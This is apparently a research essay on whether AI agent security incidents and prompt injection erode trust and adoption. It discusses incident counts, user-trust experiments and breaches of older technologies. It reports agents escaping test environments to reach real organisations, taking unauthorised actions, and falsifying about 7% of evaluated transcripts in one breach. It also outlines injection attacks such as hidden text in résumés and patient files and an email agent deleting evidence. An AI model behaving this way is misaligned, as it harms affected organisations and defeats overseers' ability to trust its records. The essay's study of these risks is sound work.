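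Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases in the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which an agent left a test environment and reached the systems of a real organisation. Sometimes the people running the test made this easy. OpenAI describes a test by an outside company, Irregular, in which the models had internet access by mistake and the name of their fictional target happened to match a real domain.

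Most of these incidents took place during training or testing, when agents may lack the safeguards that customers get. They are therefore better evidence of how well developers contain their most capable models than of how a finished product would behave in a bank. In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, neither victim was using the agent that broke in. A government agency that bans its own use of agents is still exposed to other people's agents, so lost trust could slow the agency's adoption of AI without making the agency much safer.

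### The missing denominator

A system's failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions on which it could have failed. Case reports provide only the number of failures, and that count is unreliable.

Published counts of agent incidents vary by source. METR has documented 44 cases in which large AI companies' agents falsified results, escaped from tests or did something their users hadn't wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a Manifold Security list of 59 cases between July 2025 and September 2026. Both lists probably miss many cases, because OpenAI alone had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents by October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised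 AI Agent Activity* (2026), though that figure counts organisations rather than incidents. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches, but it's unclear what that number counts.

Some incident lists also include events with no victim. The AI Incident Database, for example, contains Invariant's report on the GitHub connector, which describes only a demonstration.

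Even when the number of runs is known, the rate of unauthorised action can depend on which runs are counted. Cross cites a UK AI Security Institute study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If it covered two billion and led to 100 warnings, the rate would be one warning for every 20 million runs, more than a million times lower than the rate in the study. Neither rate applies to a hospital. Many training runs may give an agent no chance to do anything unauthorised, while a security test may offer many opportunities.

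About 700 of tens of thousands of agents took part in the Hugging Face breach, a few per cent at most. But the agents shared what they found, so the attack spread from one to the next. A company whose agents couldn't communicate would learn little about them by multiplying the 700 by an average risk per agent.

Disclosures are also slow and often incomplete. In Manifold's list, the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Without the version, a bank can't tell whether an incident involved the model it uses. OpenAI plans to publish a framework for reporting such incidents, but Fortune (2026) reports that some safety researchers doubt whether a voluntary framework will be enough.

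A developer that searches harder for incidents will find more of them. Shortly before the Australian inquiry's October hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. At the hearing, Anthropic said it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. Anthropic's agents may have behaved better, but the comparison is fair only if both companies searched equally thoroughly. Customers who compare only the number of admitted incidents may trust a company more because it searched less.

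Striking incidents also get more coverage than dull ones. An attack by hundreds of agents on a well-known company will make the news, while a clinic's assistant putting one patient's test result in another patient's letter probably won't. The clinic's error might be more common and more relevant to a buyer.

Many people who report flaws have something to sell. Invariant used its report to promote the scanner that had found the GitHub weakness, and Koi and Manifold are security companies. Their findings can still be accurate. Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak, and Postmark confirmed that the email connector was malicious. Commercial interest is a bigger problem for estimates of scale, which outsiders can rarely check. Developers, in turn, have an interest in understating the harm their own agents did, and most of what the public knows about the Medicare breach comes from OpenAI.

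### What an incident rate would need

A useful rate would start with a narrow definition. A regulator could, for example, count each time text from an outsider caused a hospital's agent to take an action the hospital hadn't authorised. This would exclude demonstrations, attacks in which criminals used their own AI, and ordinary mistakes. Cases where an agent exceeded its authorisation without an attacker would need a separate count.

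The denominator of an incident rate should fit the risk. For prompt injection, it could be the number of outside documents that agents read. For agents that exceed their authorisation, hours of unsupervised work would make more sense. Agents that can only draft text would need separate figures from agents that can make payments or change records.

The regulator would also have to know how many incidents go unnoticed or unreported. Suppose hospital agents read 50 million outside documents in a year and the regulator receives 20 reports. The true incident rate depends on what share of incidents hospitals detect and what share of those they report.

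| | Careful hospitals | Careless hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents detected | 20% | 2% |
| Share of detected incidents reported | 50% | 10% |
| Actual incidents behind 20 reports | 200 | 10,000 |
| Incidents per million documents | 4 | 200 |

The same 20 reports are compatible with rates that differ by a factor of 50. The Australian government is considering a law that would require reporting. This would raise the share of incidents reported but wouldn't reveal incidents that nobody detects. Services Australia, for example, had apparently not noticed the breach of its portal before OpenAI emailed.

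Hospitals could estimate their detection rate by planting harmless attacks, much as employers send staff fake phishing emails. If a hospital's monitoring catches 30 of 100 planted attacks, it probably misses about 70% of real ones, assuming real attacks are about as easy to notice.

Another method is to review a random sample of what agents did. If reviewers find three unauthorised actions in 10,000 randomly chosen runs, the rate is about 0.03%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.006% to 0.09%. This would take far less work than searching 50 petabytes, and reviewers could estimate how often the problem occurs instead of collecting the cases that are easiest to find. They would still miss actions that left no trace in the records. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face breach had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so the records would have to come from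 software that the agents couldn't alter.

Buyers would also need the incident rate of the system that AI would replace. Hospital staff already send records to the wrong person and fall for phishing emails. Four incidents per million documents might be better or much worse than that, depending on how often staff make such mistakes and how much harm each one does.

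## Experiments on whether people trust an insecure system less

A flaw can lower people's trust in a system only if they know about it, and customers did not know about EchoLeak in the months before it became public. In some experiments, participants use a system that researchers have secretly tampered with. In others, researchers tell participants that a system is insecure and then measure how much they trust it.

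The third link of the claim is that people trust a system less once they learn of a flaw. Only an experiment that tells participants about the flaw tests this directly. An experiment with a hidden attack mostly tests whether participants find the flaw themselves. If their trust stays high, they may not care about security or may not have noticed anything, and a reader can't tell which without knowing what they could see.

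### Hidden attacks

In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied agents that click and type on websites as a person would. They took 39 web tasks, such as looking up a flight, and altered each page in six ways. One version added a box asking for the user's credit score, another switched on a paid subscription by default, and a third put hostile instructions in a privacy policy.

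The researchers then had 39 people do six of these tasks each. They rated how willing they were to give each task to an AI agent, on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after doing it. Their willingness did not change significantly for any of the six types of attack.

The participants never saw an agent fail, although Chen and colleagues present this result as trust that holds up despite agents' frequent failures. Participants did the tasks by hand, using invented personal details, while the researchers tested the agents separately on the same pages. Of the 39 participants, 38 accepted the hostile privacy policy, so most probably didn't notice the attack, which Chen and colleagues also suggest as an explanation. People who overlook an attack on themselves learn nothing about how an agent would handle it. With 39 participants, the study would also probably miss a change in trust smaller than about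 half a standard deviation.

*Malicious LLM-based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at King's College London that randomly assigned 502 people to talk either to ordinary chatbots or to ones instructed to draw out personal details. The malicious chatbots obtained significantly more personal information. The most effective ones were friendly and sociable, and people saw little risk in talking to them. This is good evidence that a malicious system can keep people's trust, but the participants didn't know which kind of chatbot they had, so the trial can't show how they would have reacted to finding out.

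### Bad advice that people could judge

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) told 15 people that they were testing a chatbot for setting up a work laptop. Each person did five tasks on a real Windows system. For the first three, the chatbot gave sound security advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give harmful advice with plausible reasons. Eight participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it.

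Unlike the people in the study of web tasks, these participants reported less trust in the bad chatbot. They trusted it in 11 of 28 cases (39%), compared with 34 of 42 (81%) for the good one.

| Task | The bad chatbot's advice | Trusted the good chatbot | Trusted the bad chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Run several programs at once | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| Firewall | Open two ports to incoming traffic | 6 of 8 | 3 of 6 |
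| Password | Use three or four characters | 9 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 8 of 9 | 1 of 5 |
| Screen lock | Turn it off or set the longest delay | 3 of 8 | 1 of 6 |

The bad chatbot always came last, so tiredness or boredom could explain part of the difference. The numbers for each task are also very small. Still, the pattern is consistent with people judging the advice. Most computer users have heard that a three-letter password is weak, whereas two antivirus programs can sound safer than one. The good chatbot also lost trust when it gave made-up reasons for a long screen-lock delay.

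No participant realised that someone had tampered with the chatbot. One took its last few answers "with a grain of salt" but still thought it could be helpful. Participants trusted the chatbot less because its advice looked wrong, as they would after an ordinary error. Similarly, if an attacker made a hospital's AI system give absurd answers, staff might complain about its quality without the security officer ever hearing of it.

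### Wrong answers with persuasive explanations

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied an attacker who can't change an AI system's answers but can change the explanations that come with them, to get people to accept wrong answers. They showed 205 people 40 exam questions each, and every question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. A language model wrote all the explanations, using techniques such as citing statistics, walking through the reasoning or flattering the reader. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

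| Answers or participants | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings based mainly on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Ratings based mainly on the participant's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Participants with high initial trust in AI | 5.78 | 4.61 |

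People based about 65% of their ratings mainly on the explanation, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. They could tell the difference when they knew the subject. On medical and business questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. This is worrying for critical applications, although the participants were students and online workers, who would know less about medicine than a doctor.

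People who began with high trust in AI showed the largest difference in trust between right and wrong answers, rating wrong ones 1.17 points lower on a seven-point scale. Fan and colleagues count this group among the most vulnerable because it still trusted wrong answers more than other groups did. By their main measure, however, which compares trust in wrong answers with trust in right ones, this group was the best at telling them apart. This may be partly because people who start near the top of the scale have more room to lower their ratings.

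The experiment also tracked trust over the whole session. Average trust fell slightly, from about 4.9 to 4.5, and most participants' general view of AI did not change, even though 30 of the AI's 40 answers were wrong. Participants saw only the question, the answer and the explanation, so anyone who believed most of the explanations had no reason to think worse of the AI.

Fan and colleagues also report that trust dropped to nearly 2 after people had detected ten attacks in a row. This result is partly circular, because the researchers had no direct record of detection and counted any trust rating from 1 to 3 as a detected attack. A sceptical person who always gives low ratings would produce the same pattern without detecting anything. In their main comparisons, the researchers also treat 40 ratings by one person as if they came from 40 people, which exaggerates the statistical certainty of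 the results.

### People who notice

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked participants directly whether anything had seemed wrong. They built nine realistic work settings, each with an agent that an attacker had manipulated, and assigned three settings to each of 303 participants, who could talk to the agent and open the files it used.

The tasks differed in how much evidence of the attack participants could see. In the recruitment task, hidden text in a résumé changed the ranking of candidates, which a participant could have checked against the résumés. In the medical task, hidden text made the agent report a dangerously high score on a patient's depression questionnaire, which a participant could have checked by adding up the answers. The email agent sent private information to the attacker and then deleted both messages, so participants had much less evidence to find.

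With only a general disclaimer at the start, participants noticed something unusual 8.6% of the time, and 2.7% of the time they could correctly describe the attack. The 8.6% is probably a share of tasks, not of participants as the abstract says, because 85 of the 303 participants noticed something at some point. It is also a generous figure, since the researchers counted "unsure" as noticing. Participants rated the medical task the most serious of the nine, but they noticed the attack in that task only 7.3% of the time.

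The people who noticed an attack are the most interesting for the third link, because they had learned that something was wrong. But they already differed from the others before the experiment. Their average trust in AI was 3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.96 for those who noticed nothing, and more of them had seen AI fail. A simple comparison of the two groups afterwards would not separate the effect of noticing an attack from these earlier differences.

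The finding about trust during the tasks has a similar problem. People who doubted that the agent was correct noticed an attack 23.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for people who trusted it. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that trust makes people miss attacks. But spotting a strange result could also have made people doubt the agent, which would be the third link. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to decide at random who noticed an attack.

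More than 90% of the people who noticed an attack after receiving one of the stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future. This suggests that discovering an attack changes people's intentions, but they answered minutes after the experience, so the result doesn't show whether they used agents any less the following month.

### Warnings that raise trust

The warnings in the same experiment come closer to disclosure. Participants noticed an attack 8.6% of the time in the group that saw the general disclaimer, 20% in the group that saw a small reminder beside every reply, and 25% in the group that got an alert interrupting them when the agent produced something suspicious. These differences are less certain than they look, because the paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes: about 100 people in each group, or 183, 60 and 60.

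Many people who saw a reminder or an alert but missed the attack came away trusting agents more, although stronger warnings might be expected to lower trust further. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". They apparently took the warning as a sign that somebody was looking after security. People can likewise take news of a patch as a sign that a system is risky or that somebody is looking after it.

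The warnings told participants that an agent might be wrong or that one output looked suspicious, but never that an outsider had taken control. A hospital board that reads about stolen patient records gets a much clearer message and might react very differently.

Lit and colleagues describe two older experiments that gave people specific information about an AI system's quality, though not its security. Yin and colleagues found that stating a model's accuracy changed how much people trusted it, but the stated figure mattered much less once people had seen how accurate the model was in use. Chen and Sundar found that people had more trust in an emotion-reading system when they believed its training data and labels were sound.

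Both results make it plausible that bad news about security would lower trust. The first also suggests the effect would depend on experience. A bank employee who has used an assistant for a year without trouble might dismiss a report of a flaw, even though a year of ordinary use is little evidence of how well the assistant resists attacks. A member of the bank's board who has never used it would have only the report to judge it by. The third link could therefore be stronger for the people who approve a purchase than for those who use the product, but none of these experiments tested that.

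### The missing experiment

None of these studies told a randomly chosen group of participants about a specific vulnerability or breach in an AI system and then compared their trust or use with that of participants who hadn't been told. The studies didn't test the third link, so they don't show that it is weak.

Lit and colleagues came close, by accident, to measuring how disclosure affects trust. They ended each session by revealing that the chatbot had given harmful advice and teaching participants the correct settings, but they asked their last question about trust just before this. Asking it again afterwards would have given a first, rough measure of the effect, though people might also have changed their answers out of embarrassment or to please the researchers.

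A proper test could use one AI system and four randomly chosen groups:

- The first group hears nothing about flaws.
- The second hears that outsiders can make the system leak or alter records, and that no complete fix exists.
- The third hears about the same flaw and a successful repair.
- The fourth hears that the system makes ordinary mistakes which do the same amount of harm.

Comparing the second group with the first would show the effect of learning about the flaw. Comparing it with the third would show how much a repair helps, and comparing it with the fourth would show whether people mind an attacker more than an equally harmful error. Without the fourth group, a fall in trust might only mean that people dislike bad news about a product.

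The groups would have to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average trust, each group needs roughly

16 / d²

people, where d is the difference in standard deviations. A moderate effect of 0.5 takes about 64 people per group, and a smaller one of 0.3 takes about 178. Online volunteers are easy to recruit in such numbers, but hospital security officers aren't. The researchers should also watch what people do, for example by letting them pay a small sum to have a person check the AI's answer, and repeat the measurement some weeks later. Studies of breaches in older technologies can fill part of the gap, though only by analogy.

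### What moves trust when the stakes are high

People can also lose trust in an agent that does something visible without permission, even when nobody has attacked it. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students trusted it least (3.10 out of 5) when it sent an email to a professor. Their desire for it to ask for approval was also much stronger for this task (4.65 out of 5). They did not react the same way when it checked the files for a graded assignment, although the stakes were higher.

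Pochampally and colleagues think the students objected to actions that others could see and nobody could undo. There was only one task of each kind, so something else about writing to a professor might explain the result. Still, the students minded an unauthorised action even when they rated the outcome a success. They also adjusted their trust from task to task instead of losing trust in the agent altogether. A hospital that reacted the same way might stop an agent from sending letters but still let it search records. However, the students were reacting to actions they could see. They would not see a theft like the one in the email experiment, where the agent deletes the evidence, so they could not object to it.

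In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied people closer to real decisions, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In October 2023, he ran a conjoint experiment with them on AI that advises on strategy. In this kind of experiment, participants read descriptions of imaginary systems whose features vary at random, then choose between the systems or rate them. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one changes the answers.

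The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was more precise, when people kept some control over it and when there was international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko does not list resistance to attack among the main influences, but officers may still care about it, because a conjoint experiment can't measure the effect of a feature that its descriptions leave out.

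The method would suit the missing experiment well. A researcher could describe hospital systems that differ in price, accuracy, human control and known vulnerabilities, and ask the people who buy them to choose. The descriptions would disclose the flaw, so the researcher would know that participants had learned of it. The results would also show how much extra accuracy or human control makes up for a known weakness. The choices would still be hypothetical, made without a budget or a competitor.

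### Using a system without trusting it

Even a clear fall in trust might not reduce use. In *Exploring the Artificial Intelligence "Trust Paradox"* (2023), Kreps, George and colleagues asked members of the American public about AI in areas such as surgery, self-driving cars and police surveillance, and found that willingness to use it could exceed trust in it. The gap was especially clear for police surveillance. People's reasons included a fear of missing out, a belief that the benefits outweighed the risks, and a hope that later versions would deserve more trust.

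The small experiment on security advice found the same thing in people's behaviour. Four participants rated their trust in the chatbot very low but followed its advice anyway. One of them opened the two firewall ports and later wrote that a chatbot couldn't be trusted to help an average person secure a computer. Some said they hadn't known what else to do. The experiment made this more likely, because participants had no internet access and the instructions directed them to the chatbot, but hospital staff may also have no better alternative.

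That experiment may also understate how often trust and use diverge. When a participant gave the middle rating of 3 out of 5, the researchers decided whether to count it as trust based partly on what the person had done, which makes trust and use agree more often than they otherwise would.

A definition of trust can hide the difference between trusting a system and using it. In his study of officers, Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, so his results have no obvious place for someone who uses a system while doubting it. Such people matter for the claim about adoption because they would report distrust in a survey but still count as customers in sales figures.

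Low trust can affect a system's use in other ways. Lushenko notes that sceptical soldiers may intervene in an AI's decisions so often that they lose the benefits it was supposed to bring. A hospital could likewise keep a system that its doctors distrust, paying for both the licence and the hours they spend redoing its work. A count of adopting hospitals would not show this change. Researchers would have to measure how often doctors overrule the system, and whether they started to do so after hearing about a flaw.

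## What security failures did to trust in earlier technologies

The experiments on AI systems measured trust within minutes of something going wrong. With older technologies, researchers have compared people's trust before and after a real breach, and gone back to the same people months later. Few such comparisons exist yet for generative AI. Older technologies have also been around long enough to show whether organisations kept using them after a flaw became public.

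### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In 2015, a researcher working with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, built a personality quiz for Facebook. About 270,000 people logged in to it, and the app also collected data on their Facebook friends, for a total of 87 million records. Facebook discovered this late in 2015 and banned the app but didn't tell the people affected. Newspapers broke the story in March 2018, and on 9 April Facebook began telling users whether the app had taken their data.

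Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues (2026), in *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*, used these notices as a natural experiment. They surveyed American Facebook users on 7 and 8 April, just before the notices went out, and again about two weeks later. Of the 380 people in both surveys, 104 had learned that they were victims and 276 that they weren't. The researchers then calculated

effect = (change among victims) − (change among other users)

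Anything that moved both groups equally, such as further bad press, cancels out.

On a scale from 1 to 7, victims' average trust in Facebook fell from about 3.61 to 3.39, while other users' trust stayed at about 3.65. The effect was a fall of 0.23 points, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. In November, the researchers surveyed 183 of the same people again, including 52 victims.

| Outcome (scale from 1 to 7) | Effect after two weeks | Effect after six months | Approximate 95% interval at six months |
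|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.23 | 0.11 | −0.20 to 0.42 |
| Intention to keep using Facebook | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.01 to 0.73 |
| Feeling connected to others on Facebook | −0.36 | 0.00 | −0.33 to 0.33 |
| Anger and sense of violation | 0.41 | 0.10 | −0.27 to 0.47 |
| Belief that Facebook had broken its obligations | 0.58 | 0.31 | −0.16 to 0.78 |

After six months, none of the differences between victims and other users was statistically significant, and Schlackl and colleagues conclude that the effects had faded. The evidence for this is fairly good for trust, because the interval just excludes a fall as large as the original one. It is much weaker for the belief that Facebook had broken its obligations, because that interval still includes the original effect.

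The study also can't show what the scandal did to Facebook users in general. The first survey took place three weeks after the newspaper reports, so if those reports had already lowered everyone's trust, the comparison wouldn't detect it. There is also no sign that any trust lost this way came back. Among people who weren't victims, trust was 0.10 points lower in November than in April, a difference that could be chance. Victims and non-victims may have ended up with similar levels of trust because both still distrusted Facebook. The study shows least about the non-victims, who are in the same position as a hospital board that reads about a breach at another hospital.

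Victims' intention to keep using Facebook fell mainly among those who had logged in to the quiz themselves. Among the 77 victims exposed by a friend, the drop in intention disappeared, but the loss of trust remained.

### When leaving is expensive

Someone who distrusts Facebook may stay because their friends are there. Economists use the term "switching costs" for what a person loses by leaving, such as contacts, stored photographs and the time to set up elsewhere. To study these costs, Schlackl and colleagues ran an experiment with 653 people and an invented social network. Half read that most of their friends used only this network and that they had stored a lot there. The other half read that their friends were spread over several networks and that they had shared little. Everyone then read that a breach had exposed their data.

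The locked-in participants were 1.21 points more willing to stay than those who could easily leave, and trusted the network 0.45 points more. They also reported more inner conflict. Schlackl and colleagues explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's attitudes, which people can reduce by thinking better of a service they can't leave. But nobody rated the network before the breach or without one, so people might prefer a network that all their friends use whether or not it has been breached.

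Participants answered again three or ten days later. Those who could easily leave were now 0.22 points more willing to stay and felt less violated, but their trust had risen by only 0.02 points. Trust didn't rise among the locked-in participants either. In the Facebook survey, by contrast, the gap in trust closed. The new result suggests that people can become willing to use a service again without trusting it any more. But the delay was short, and the researchers told the ten-day group to imagine that six months had passed.

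### Earlier studies of breaches

Schlackl and colleagues list 21 earlier studies of how individuals react to breaches, 12 of them about real breaches and nine about invented ones. Ten of the 21 examine what companies did afterwards, such as apologising or paying compensation, and can't show how much damage the breach itself did. Studies that measured a direct loss of trust used invented breaches. The three that followed actual victims of real breaches measured behaviour:

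- Customers of a retailer spent less and switched between its sales channels. Schlackl and colleagues give the fall in spending as 32%.
- Users of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, searched and sent messages less and deleted more photographs.
- Customers of Zomato, a food delivery company, made fewer digital payments and paid in cash more often.

These changes were generally short-lived. The Zomato customers' response is the most suggestive for AI because they withheld something from the company without necessarily leaving. A hospital could similarly keep an AI system but stop giving it patients' records.

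Schlackl and Pethig (2024), in *Wait, Is This Dangerous For Me?*, came closer to the experiment missing for AI, because some of their participants heard of no breach. In a pilot, they asked 95 Americans to name their mobile phone provider. One group then read about a breach at that provider, another read about a breach at a competitor, and a third read nothing. Trust in one's own provider averaged 4.17 out of 7 after news of a breach there and 4.41 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With about 33 people in each of these groups, the pilot would probably miss any effect smaller than 0.7 standard deviations, so it can't show that people don't care about breaches.

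Schlackl and Pethig also cite research that found breaches had little or no effect on companies' annual returns and sales. This evidence makes a lasting consumer boycott of AI after an ordinary data breach look unlikely. But consumers can ignore a breach that a bank's risk committee would take seriously, and none of the 21 studies examined such a committee.

### Attacks on infrastructure and elections

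Hospitals, power grids and elections are closer to critical applications than social networks are, but experiments on attacks against them have had mixed results. Matzkin, Shandler and Canetti (2024), in *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust*, showed simulated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to 607 people in the United States, 594 in the United Kingdom and 627 in Israel. The attacks didn't reduce trust in the government's ability to protect people, and in the United States they increased it by making people angry.

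*Cyberattacks Shake Voters’ Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party* (Shandler, DeMattee and Schneier, 2025) describes a study that surveyed more than 3,000 US voters before and after the 2024 presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch invented news reports about attacks on election systems, reports about attacks on other infrastructure such as the power grid, or neutral reports. Reports of attacks lowered trust in the election, even when the target was the power grid. Belief in an accurate count fell by nearly twice as much among people who had voted on digital machines as among those who had voted by post.

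The findings were still under peer review when Georgia Tech republished the essay in June 2025, and the essay gives few figures. It reports that two-thirds of Democratic voters became more sceptical of the election result, but not how many did so after the neutral reports. Many of them might have become sceptical anyway because their candidate had just lost.

The two studies may both be right, because they asked about different kinds of trust. When a foreign enemy attacks a power station, people can be angry at the enemy and look to the government for protection. When someone attacks a voting system, people have to trust the system that was attacked, and they can't see whether it still works. Existing beliefs could also matter. Shandler and colleagues write that nearly half of Americans already questioned whether elections were fair. *Fear over facts* (Dor, Shandler and colleagues, 2024)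 surveyed people immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital and found that preconceptions shaped how they interpreted it.

Sample size could explain part of the difference. Even if Matzkin and colleagues divided each country's participants into only two equal groups, they would probably miss effects below about 0.23 standard deviations, while a study of 3,000 people can detect smaller ones. But a small sample doesn't explain why trust rose in the United States.

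An attack on a hospital's AI system has more in common with the attack on voting systems than with the attack on the power grid, because patients have to rely on the system that the attacker misled and often can't check its output. If an attack on the power grid does lower trust in elections, an incident at one AI company could also damage trust in another company's product.

### Dutch voting machines

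The Netherlands gave up electronic voting machines because of security flaws, although most voters still trusted them. By 2006, a large majority of voters used the machines. Local governments liked them because officials otherwise have to unfold and hand-count huge paper ballots, which can list more than 600 candidates in a general election.

*Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009) reports that the official requirements for voting machines dealt mostly with faults under normal conditions. They allowed a failure rate of one in a million for storing votes, for example, but didn't mention recounts. Nedap's machines, the most common type, left no paper record.

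A pressure group called "We don't trust voting computers" formed around June 2006. Its founder, Rop Gonggrijp, obtained some Nedap machines and took them apart. On 4 October, seven weeks before a general election, a national television programme showed the group's findings. Anyone with access to a machine's chips could replace them and make it miscount without leaving a trace. Radio signals from the display could also reveal how someone was voting.

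The government replaced the chips with ones that could not be reprogrammed, sealed the machines, and asked the intelligence service to investigate the radio signals. The service found a worse leak in a second type of machine, made by Sdu, and the minister suspended that type three weeks before the election. The suspension affected about 10% of voters.

Two commissions reported in 2007. The one on future elections, which included Jacobs, recommended machines that would print each vote on paper for the voter to check. The government announced on the same day that it would withdraw the rules under which it approved voting machines. On 1 October, according to NDI's *Netherlands* (2013), a court withdrew approval from all the Nedap machines. Engineers built a ballot printer shielded against radio leaks, but it weighed almost 100 kg, and testing thousands of printers looked too complicated. In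 May 2008, the government returned to paper. In 2016, the lower house of parliament rejected a bill to revive electronic voting, according to a later update to the blog post *Dutch govt to explore electronic voting again* (2015).

Surveys suggest that most Dutch voters still trusted voting machines after the flaw became public, although the full title of *E-Voting in the Netherlands* (2008) describes a move "from General Acceptance to General Doubt in Two Years". *Trust and distrust in electoral technologies* (Duenas-Cid, 2024) cites election studies in which the share of voters with high trust in the machines fell from 84% in 2006 to 69% in 2010. In 2010, 47% still preferred machines and 24% preferred paper. The 2006 study covered the November election, so many people probably answered after the television programme had shown a machine being hacked. If so, the studies have no clean measurement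 from before the flaw became public, and 84% is remarkably high for so soon after the programme.

Public distrust therefore explains little of the withdrawal. Duenas-Cid interviewed activists, officials and researchers who had taken part, and they described a ministry that couldn't answer the group's criticisms. One interviewee said the activists would have lost in court without the radio signals, because the constitution protects the secrecy of the vote but not its integrity. The leak of individual votes gave the court a reason to act, although the possibility of a rigged election was arguably the worse flaw.

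### Cloud computing

Cloud computing means running software and keeping data on another company's machines, and businesses worried about its security from the start. In 2008, the market research company IDC asked 244 IT executives about the cloud, and about three-quarters rated security as a significant challenge, a larger share than for any other problem. In 2023, the software company Flexera reported that controlling costs had overtaken security as the leading challenge in its annual survey of cloud users, for the first time in more than a decade. By then, companies commonly kept even sensitive data in the cloud.

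Major breaches didn't reverse the move to cloud computing. In 2019, the US bank Capital One disclosed that an intruder had got through a firewall the bank had misconfigured and taken data on about 100 million people in the United States from its storage in Amazon's cloud. A regulator fined Capital One $80 million, but the bank stayed with Amazon and closed the last of its own data centres in 2020.

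Buyers who name security as a challenge may still be willing to buy and mean only that it needs work. They could also start with unimportant data, and their own servers weren't necessarily safer. The worry may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how fast banks and hospitals would have adopted the technology without it. But these are reasons not to expect slow adoption just because security tops a survey of challenges.

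### What carries over to generative AI

Three histories can't establish which differences between them mattered, but four look important.

| | Facebook | Dutch voting machines | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy alternative | No, for people whose friends were all there | Paper ballots | Own servers, with the cost of running them |
| Who could end its use | Each user | Ministers, parliament and the courts | Each customer |
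| Visible harm | Misused data, with little effect that users could feel | No proven fraud, but a televised demonstration | Large thefts of data |
| Credible fix | Tighter limits on what apps could collect | None that was practical for the radio signals | Better configuration by customers |
| What happened to use | Disputed, though Facebook claimed continued growth | Ended | Grew |

Many hospitals and banks can still do without generative AI because they have the staff and procedures they used before it. An early flaw therefore threatens adoption more than a late one. Once a hospital has built an AI system into its patient records and reassigned the people who did the work, leaving becomes harder, as it is for the locked-in user of a social network. A bank that distrusts one supplier can also switch to another, which would hurt the first supplier without slowing the adoption of AI. Switching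 may reduce the risk, since some models resist attacks better than others, but prompt injection affects them all.

Individual buyers mostly decide whether to use AI, as they did with the cloud, and no single minister can end its use everywhere. But public bodies have more influence in critical applications, where a medical regulator or banking supervisor could stop a particular use across a whole sector. ANSSI and its partners already advise organisations to limit the automation of critical actions. The Dutch case also suggests that the flaw with the greatest effect may be one that breaks a law. Many countries legally protect the confidentiality of patients' records, so a flaw that exposes them could stop a hospital system sooner than one that causes wrong advice, even if the wrong advice does more harm.

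Visible harm seems to affect trust less than is commonly claimed. Capital One stayed in the cloud after a huge data theft, while the Dutch government withdrew its voting machines without proof that anyone had rigged an election. But without a paper record, nobody could prove that past counts had been honest either. A hospital whose AI agent keeps no reliable record of what it read and did would face the same difficulty after a demonstration like EchoLeak. Gomez and Shandler, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that leaders should release more information after a cyberattack, because people feel less dread once they understand its limited scope. This can help only if investigators know the scope and it is in fact limited.

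The comparison with the cloud is weakest on whether a credible fix exists. Capital One's mistake had a known remedy, as SQL injection does, whereas no known method makes a language model ignore every hidden instruction. Buyers may not need a complete cure, though. Cloud customers still lose data, but they can take precautions that an auditor can check. Limits on an agent's permissions could serve the same purpose, since an auditor can confirm that an agent that reads outside email cannot make payments. The limits would also have to leave the agent useful. The Dutch engineers had a shielded printer that was impractical for polling stations, and a hospital could likewise find CaMeL impractical, since it fails at many ordinary tasks even though it stops nearly all attacks in tests.

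## Surveys of companies and the public

Surveys can show whether a company paused an AI project after buying the system, and why, which sales figures can't. In several recent surveys, most companies had slowed, restricted or stopped some AI work. This would support the last link of the claim if they did so because security flaws had lowered their trust, but few of the questions were precise enough to establish that.

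### Paused projects

FTI Consulting, which advises companies on risk and communications, surveyed 1,600 decision-makers and reported in autumn 2026 that 60% of large companies had slowed, paused or pulled back an AI deployment. Infobae's *El 49% de las grandes empresas españolas no ha frenado ningún proyecto* (2026) reports that in the same survey, 38% of companies across seven countries had not slowed or paused any deployment in the previous twelve months for regulatory, reputational or trust reasons.

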